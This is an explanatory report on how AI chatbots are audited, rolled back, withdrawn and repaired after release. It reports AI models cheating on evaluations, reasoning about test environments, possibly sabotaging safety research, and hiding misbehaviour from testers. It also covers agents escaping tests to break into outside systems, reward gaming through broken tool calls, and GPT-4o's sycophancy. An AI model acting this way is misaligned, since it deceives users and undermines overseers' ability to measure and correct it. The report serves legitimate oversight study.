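Both companies can remove confidential information from reports. The evaluators may tell readers about these cuts and whether they affected the conclusions. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full report to the Safety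 and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols, and Transluce's agreement gives OpenAI the right to see the report before release. Such a right gives a company some control over timing, because the evaluators have to wait for its response.

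These terms are better than earlier ones. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of its August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did not redact anything. In June, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on private information. METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its evaluation of that model as "robust formal oversight".

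METR's first report under the new terms, on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research, shows both the value of inside access and its main weakness. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public August report said the effect was "not yet" a factor of two, while in the private version the company considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from figures in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had, and only someone with both versions could have discovered this.

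Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

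For people harmed by a released chatbot, the bigger limitation is what the assessments cover. OpenAI's first four assessments focus on training and on models used inside the company. None is meant to establish how many suicidal users received a harmful answer from ChatGPT, when managers found out, or whether a later fix reduced the number. Auditors working inside a company would be well placed to answer those questions if the company let them.

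### Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

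The first point has reasonable replies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in a company they assess nor depend on it financially. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

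That disagreement was fairly mild, so it doesn't show what would happen after a damaging one. Gyges' point about authority is much harder to answer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that they choose who carries out the reviews. An organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be cautious even if nobody asks it to. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, and so would having a regulator choose the auditors.

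Tests of public products avoid most of the problem. The Canadian team needed no invitation, and neither did the research group AI Forensics when it measured the output of the chatbot Grok. They still depended on the companies in smaller ways. A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, so the cleanest test would use a new account each time. But opening thousands of accounts is impractical and could break the companies' rules.

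### Results that expire

The system an audit describes may not exist for long. Some of the Canadian results were out of date before the team had finished collecting them. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, 113 days after the date the assessment applied to.

Auditors can solve most of this problem for public products by repeating the tests after every update, because the tests are cheap and largely automatic. Investigations inside a company take months, but some of their findings still apply when the model changes, such as a finding that the company's monitoring misses half of its internal systems or that nobody is responsible for acting on an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues similarly that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

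### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave better when it suspects that somebody is testing it, so a pass is less informative than a failure. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice during an audit has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test, but one that refuses might have answered a real user differently. Steel and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. This is probably right, though a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might also answer more freely than it would if it thought the request was real.

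*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models sabotage safety research when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. It also examines whether the models can tell such a test from real use. Knowing how easily they can do so helps an auditor decide how much to trust a result that shows no sabotage.

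Auditors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol through the API and saw the model reason about the test environment. The model also cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. METR estimated that the model could complete software tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, but the estimate rose to more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

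METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would not necessarily be more reassured, since the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which is true from ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

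Auditors can avoid this difficulty by studying records of real use, because most of those conversations were not tests. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes searching for models' attempts to escape control during ordinary use inside the company. In an equivalent audit of a consumer chatbot, outsiders would read a random sample of customers' conversations, including some of the most private ones.

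## When can a harmful model be rolled back or withdrawn?

An audit or many complaints may convince a company that its newest model is doing harm, but training a corrected version can take months. In the meantime, the company can put the previous version back into service (a rollback) or remove the model without restoring an earlier one (a withdrawal). Both can work quickly because the company doesn't first have to find out why the model went wrong. But a rollback helps only if the earlier version was better, and either works only on copies the company still controls.

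### How a rollback works

A trained model is a set of very large files. Old versions are cheap to store, but keeping one ready for use costs more. A model can answer questions only while its weights are loaded in the memory of specialised chips. If a company is using all those chips for the new version, it must reload the old one before switching back. A cautious company therefore keeps some servers running the old version for a while after each release. It also saves the system prompt, filter settings and tool descriptions used with that version.

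Large services often release a new version gradually. Routing software sends perhaps 1 per cent of conversations to the new version and the rest to the old one, and engineers compare the two before raising the share. To roll back, they reduce the share to zero, usually in steps, because returning all the traffic at once could overload the servers running the old version.

If an update to the invented chatbot, which has a million conversations a day, raised the rate of harmful ones from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, a full release would produce 100 harmful conversations a day. Releasing the update to 1 per cent of the traffic would produce about one a day. The gradual release prevents nearly all of the damage, but it leaves engineers with about seven harmful conversations to find among 70,000 at the end of a week. If nobody finds them, the company will probably go ahead with the full release.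 Gradual release therefore protects users best against failures that are common and that the company has thought to measure.

Before engineers restore the old version, they need to check that it still works with the rest of the system. If they rewrote the system prompt to curb one of the new version's habits, that prompt may make the old version refuse too much. Tools may also have changed. Suppose the pharmacy's drug-interaction checker began to require a new request format when the model was updated. The checker would reject the old model's requests, and the assistant might then answer without checking for interactions, which is how the customer on warfarin came to harm.

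A rollback leaves in place the notes that the faulty version saved about users, along with any unfinished conversations. If a conversation already contains twenty bad replies, the older model may well continue in the same way. All these checks become harder as the old version ages, so a rollback is easiest within days of an update.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

The best-documented rollback of a chatbot took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.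 About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The flaw came from training feedback. During post-training, the developer scores each of the model's answers with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much weight each signal gets. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

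A simple example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns. Let P be the score from the main reward signal, T the score from users' thumbs, and w the weight on thumbs, so that the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

Suppose an honest answer scores P = 0.8 and T = 0.4, while a flattering one scores P = 0.5 and T = 0.9. If w is 0.1, the honest answer wins 0.76 to 0.54. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer wins 0.66 to 0.64. The honest answer's lead on the main signal, P, is the same in both cases, but at the higher w it no longer decides the result.

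In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The changes included the thumbs signal, fresher data and better use of memory, and each had looked beneficial alone. Users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that they generally did. In its first account, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Both accounts come from the company, and neither includes figures that would let an outsider check the diagnosis.

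Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written standard for how models should behave, the Model Spec, discourages it. But no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

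A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would have collected more of the same approval that had helped cause the problem. A flaw in a signal is hard to notice when a company uses similar signals to train a model and to judge it. The testers' discomfort was vague, but it deserved more weight than it got because it was a different kind of evidence.

OpenAI monitored early use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The first mitigation came a little over three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

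The rollback was easier for OpenAI because the flaw was common enough to become obvious within days, the previous version had been in service until that week, and users had had little time to depend on the new one. Even so, people who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner had little official information to compare it with. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively, and its release notes included too little about the changes.

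### Choosing how much to switch off

A company can restrict a deployed model without removing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, gives an early list of five kinds of restriction. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, but the same restrictions could apply to more ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

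| Restriction | Examples from the list | Likely effect on dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block particular people, or admit only approved customers | Small, because ordinary users receive the advice |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Fewer bad answers, but also fewer good ones |
| On capabilities | Filter outputs, reset long sessions, limit what the model can do unsupervised | Stops the advice that the filter recognises |
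| On uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, remove access to tools | Large if the company can tell which conversations are medical |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Complete, but useful medical answers disappear too |

A company can combine these measures, or withdraw individual features, as xAI did with some of Grok's. Automatic triggers suit failures that spread before people can meet to discuss them. Other failures need human judgement, especially if a false alarm would cut off a hospital's access to the model.

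*Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which partial measures are not enough. Attackers find ways around a model's filters faster than its developer can patch them, and the model starts giving instructions for making a dangerous virus. The company considers keeping access for trusted customers but decides that attackers could hijack their accounts, so it cuts off access for everyone. Customers who use the model for safety-critical work are the first to get help moving to less capable systems or human operators.

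Deciding to roll back or withdraw a model is much easier if the company has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds for action in advance, decide who has the authority to act, arrange fallbacks, and state in customer contracts that access may be restricted. Otherwise the company will have to settle these questions during a crisis, when a shutdown would cost it money and might send its customers to a less careful competitor.

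Companies' promises are less definite about when to act. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These promises cover what happens before and at a release, but not how much harm would trigger a rollback or how soon it would have to follow.

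In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. For its Claude Fable 5 model, it therefore combined strong safeguards with monitoring meant to detect successful attacks and shut them down quickly. It also required that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study such attacks. These measures are meant to stop misuse while the model stays in service, and the statement sets no level of misuse at which Anthropic itself would withdraw the model.

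### When going back does not help

Sometimes the previous version is no safer, or is worse in a different way. The Gemini Flash update in the Canadian audit, for example, made the model safer on self-harm but worse on cyberbullying. A rollback would have reversed both changes and exposed suicidal users to more dangerous answers, so a filter for cyberbullying would have been the better choice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company may need to withdraw several versions at once if it can't tell whether an earlier one has the same flaw.

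A rollback also cannot fix a flaw that was there from the beginning. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, recounts that Adam Raine began asking ChatGPT about suicide in January 2025 and died on 11 April. The flattering update came out two weeks later, so returning to the version from before 24 April could not have corrected whatever went wrong in those conversations. OpenAI disputes that it was to blame.

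When a first release goes wrong, the developer has no earlier version to restore. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that invented false statements, after three days. Withdrawing them caused little disruption because hardly anyone had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as other businesses came to rely on them. Withdrawal is still not rare. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in more than half of the incidents they studied, but that figure covers all kinds of AI system, many of them easier to do without than a general-purpose model.

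### What users lose

Users can strongly resist losing a model, as they later did with GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and people who had become emotionally attached to the old model protested. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained in January that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

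OpenAI had not presented the replacement as a response to harm, so the protest is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe. It does show that withdrawing a model can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A writer may lose a working method, and a lonely person may lose what feels like a companion. These losses are real even if the attachment was unhealthy, and a sudden withdrawal may be hardest on the people the company most needs to protect.

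Yet users' affection for a model is also poor evidence that it is good for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, the trait OpenAI had tried to reduce in April 2025. A company that decides whether to keep a model based on user protests is relying on much the same signal as thumbs-up ratings. It would hear from users who miss the model, but seldom from those the model had quietly talked into a bad decision.

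The second retirement went more slowly. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said it had used the protesters' feedback to make newer models warmer and easier to customise. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be many people, although only subscribers had been able to choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them were already building their own versions. Software developers could also still use GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so the model was not completely withdrawn.

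Fifteen days' notice seems reasonable for an ordinary retirement, but a harmful model can keep doing harm during that time. The invented chatbot with ten harmful conversations a day would have 150 more. A company can avoid some of this harm by closing the model to new users at once and giving existing users a short period, with stricter filters, to save their work and move to something else. If the danger is severe enough, the company has to withdraw the model without notice, even though this disrupts users.

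### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the model runs on computers the company controls. If the company has published the weights, it can delete the download page, release a safer version and ask hosting firms to stop offering the old one, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for them. Copies of leaked weights also keep working. Even if 99 per cent of copies were deleted, anybody who still had one could make more.

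Publishing a corrected version of an open model prevents some kinds of harm better than others. If the model gives bad medical advice by mistake, most people who run it would presumably be glad to switch if they heard about the new version, and this could prevent much of the harm. A corrected version would do little about someone who uses the model to write malicious software, because that person has good reason to keep the old one.

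One advantage of open weights for users is that nobody can suddenly take the model away. A hospital that has tested a model for one task can keep running that exact version for years. But the hospital then has to watch for failures and decide when to stop using the model. The developer can't reliably withdraw an open model after publishing it.

### Who else can order a withdrawal?

Companies usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw a model, but governments can force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive, issued under an export law, that barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

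Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, hardly any developer could release a new model.

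The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

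Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and the government may have known things it did not share. Still, export controls are a clumsy way to correct a model. They govern who may use it rather than how it behaves, and a developer that doesn't know the reason for an order can't tell what to fix. But they do work quickly, and Anthropic moved to disable both models the day the directive arrived.

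The European Union has a slower procedure that lawmakers designed for AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
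2. Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or have others test it, and require the developer to give access.
3. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

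An order under Article 93 normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The dialogue gives the developer the explanation that Anthropic said it lacked in June, but harm may continue during the talks. Members of the public can also start the process by complaining to the EU's AI Office about a suspected breach within its remit, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business site Yicai.

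In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to retrieve or disable what customers already have. The distinction hardly matters for a model like Fable 5, because the developer can do both by switching it off. It matters much more for open weights, because the Commission could order a developer to stop distributing them, but the developer couldn't meaningfully recall copies people have already downloaded.

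On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. So far it has mostly asked developers for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 developers received them, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office.

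In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

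These are awkward first cases for the new powers because it is uncertain whether the rules cover models that escape from a test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. The rules would cover a chatbot already on sale in Europe, but the Commission would have to show that the harm was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model from everyone else who uses it.

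## How do failures in use lead to a corrected model?

A rollback can't remove a flaw that every earlier version shares. If a chatbot has always tended to agree with people who are losing touch with reality, its developer has to repair the chatbot. Engineers reproduce the failure, find the part of the system that caused it, and write a test that detects it. They then choose a fix, check that it doesn't make anything else worse, and release it gradually.

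### From one bad answer to a test

Suppose a frightened man tells a chatbot that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and after forty messages the chatbot agrees with him. Engineers start by replaying all forty messages on the version he used, because the same claim in a new chat may get a sensible answer. They then remove one part of the system at a time. If the bad answers stop when they delete the system's saved notes about the man, the notes were part of the cause. If the bad answers continue when they run the model alone, the fault is in the weights.

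After a failure is noticed, engineers still have to work out how training caused it, and if they find the cause late, the next model can have the same fault. ChatGPT's models once developed a harmless but persistent habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced it to a reward signal that gave higher scores to answers containing these creatures, and Gizmodo reports that the habit spread beyond ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired that personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more common again.

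Like outside auditors, the engineers need more than the original conversation to test a fix. They write variants with other delusions, wordings and lengths, keep some of them out of training, and add harmless requests, such as help with a novel about mind-reading pilots. Users' complaints are a good source of tests, which can catch the same mistakes in every later version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) measured factual errors partly with conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong.

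### Choosing a remedy

The times below are rough and leave out the work of finding the fault.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | How widely it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Every conversation, but the model may follow it unevenly | Changes the tone of unrelated answers |
| Filter, or routing to another model | Days, if a suitable classifier exists | Conversations that the classifier recognises | Blocks or diverts harmless requests |
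| Added memory | Minutes for each correction, once the memory system exists | Situations that resemble a recorded one | A wrong or badly matched note misleads later answers |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples) | Days to weeks | Can reach wordings that nobody listed | Worsens other behaviour |
| Full retraining | Months | Can remove causes in the data or reward signals | Changes everything at once |

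Companies often combine a quick remedy with a slower one. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive topics to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI released a retrained default model in October.

A filter can also compensate for a model that has become worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, in testing, the new model produced forbidden sexual content more often than its two predecessors. OpenAI released it with safeguards outside the model to reduce such content in ChatGPT. This is a reasonable way to avoid delaying a release, but it can become permanent. The next model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored even lower on sexual content, and OpenAI again relied on outside safeguards.

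### Checking for regressions

To compare a model fairly before and after an update, testers can give both versions the same prompts and look at the answers that changed. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, an update makes 40 acceptable answers bad and 20 bad answers acceptable, so the score falls from 90 to 88 per cent. If the update had made no real difference, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only a little more than 1 per cent of the time. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, the scores could easily differ by two points through chance alone.

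OpenAI used McNemar's test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor. The new model was significantly worse on gore and sexual content, and not significantly different in the other six categories.

Some regressions are closely related to the improvement. GPT-5.3 Instant got better at asking for missing information in conversations about health, but worse at handling emergencies, especially at judging whether to ask for more information before referring someone to care.

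Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested how it would behave in ordinary use, which difficult test prompts don't show. It took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. This method is inexpensive and realistic, but it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new answer, so it may miss harm that develops over many exchanges.

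A gradual release fills that gap, but rare harms are hard to detect in a small trial. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and an update doubles the rate. With 200,000 conversations on each version, engineers would expect two harmful conversations from the old version and four from the new, a difference that chance often produces. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that its early measurements from live trials have wide error bars.

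### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The most fully documented repair of a chatbot is OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, which was meant to make it respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, to self-harm and suicide, and to emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company defined the possible harms, began to measure them, checked its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and the product, and measured again.

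More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the answers of different models, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour and used them to train and score the model.

| Subject | Fall in bad answers in real use (estimate) | Acceptable answers on OpenAI's automated test, August to October version | Fall in bad answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Users showing signs in a given week |
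|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% | 0.07% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% | 0.15% |

Each automated test contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the score of 27 per cent doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled most real conversations of this kind. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the new model's improvement. If a company selects cases because one model fails them, a second model that is no better overall but fails on different cases will score higher.

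The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, bad answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of 89 per cent, while the clinicians found a drop of 39 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers, and random disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller.

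But the automated scores relied on the same guides that had shaped the model's training. OpenAI had similarly trained and judged the flattering GPT-4o with signals that resembled each other. The clinicians' ratings are therefore the better evidence, and they still support a substantial improvement, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians.

The estimates from real use matter most to users and are the hardest to check. OpenAI gave no absolute rate of bad answers, and it can count them only in conversations that its software detects. After a 65 per cent fall, 35 bad answers remain for every 100 there were before. Even at ChatGPT's April 2025 level of 500 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent would be 750,000 people, so a small remaining error rate could affect many of them. Outsiders can't repeat the automated tests either. Willison, a software developer, complained that OpenAI had published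 "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

The update had few measured side effects. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), scores improved in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content and fell in the other, extremism, from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent. On a set of about 4,000 factual questions, the share of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent.

### Did the repair last?

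OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant on 12 November, less than six weeks after the update. In difficult test conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, it did slightly worse than the October version but better than the August one. In live trials it seemed slightly better on mental health and possibly worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result.

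Self-harm scores have moved up and down since then. On the version of the test that OpenAI used in May 2026, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable answers 84 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 Instant 94 per cent, and GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant 88 per cent each. GPT-5.2 scored highest, but it also irritated users by telling them to take a breath and assuring them that they were not broken. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI used such feedback to make GPT-5.3 less likely to treat ordinary questions as crises. OpenAI doesn't connect this change with the lower self-harm score, and the timing could be a coincidence. Still, a model that responds to weaker signs of distress will tend to catch more real cases and bother more people who are fine.

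These scores can be compared only within one document. For non-violent crime, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant a score of 66 per cent in March 2026 and 91 per cent in May. The company says it may test later versions of old models and that its tests vary. Whatever the reason, a reader who compared the old model's March score with the new model's May score would see a large improvement that might not exist.

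In 2026, OpenAI introduced tests for GPT-5.3 Instant in which a simulated user reacts to each answer, so that conversations can go wrong gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a form of added memory in which a separate model writes short notes about signs of danger in earlier chats. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time if a serious concern arises. With the notes and further training, safe responses on difficult tests spanning several chats rose by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others.

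The announcement gives no underlying scores, so the 39 per cent could be a rise from 60 to 83 or from 20 to 28. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant further gains in September on conversations where no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which helps a company notice if an old fault returns. Two months later, 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses were still harmful in CCDH's test of promises about children, so higher internal scores do not establish how well the product protects people.

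### Learning directly from users

A system that learned from its users could shorten this process. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, turns users' reactions to its coding model into reward signals and retrains the model on them about every five hours. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's account, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Programming is well suited to this method because the company can see whether a user keeps the code.

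Developers can also leave the weights frozen and store corrections as text. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, some learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions if they had failed. The agents with memory then wrote rules of the form "when this happens, do that", which they could look up later.

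| Model | No memory | Learned whether it succeeded | Also received corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (open weights) | 6.4% of attempts succeeded | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Each model also did better with rules the other had written, so a stored correction can remain useful after a company replaces its model. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, which a developer has to repeat for each new model.

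The feedback in this experiment was always correct, which real feedback isn't always, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The corrections helped mainly when the same situation came back. On their first attempt at a task, agents with memory did about as well as those without, even though the memory already held rules from many other tasks. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the tasks had too little in common. Even when the Mistral agent that received corrections had succeeded at a task, it failed the same task on its next attempt about a third of the time.

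### When thanks teach the wrong lesson

A user's reaction shows whether an answer pleased them, which is different from whether it was good. A person who wants reassurance may reward flattery, and a polite person may thank an assistant that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) measured what happens when a model learns from such reactions for weeks. The 127 simulated runs lasted up to a year and used very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each night, software trained a small add-on to the weights, using the day's attempts that a "judge" had accepted as successful.

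In a simulated shop, models started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. In a year-long version, the model judged itself but could also read the user's comments, and the average score ended at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate program to judge the simulated users' words. One version mistook polite farewells for approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three of these wrongly approved failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day. An improved version accepted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp could not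 establish why the scores fell.

Reading users accurately didn't help when the users were mistaken. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and they often thanked it when it had not. As a result, 80 per cent of the examples used for training were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent in a month. Even when it learned only from real successes, its overall rate fell to 13 per cent. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, where it improved slightly. It got much worse at phone support, which it never practised.

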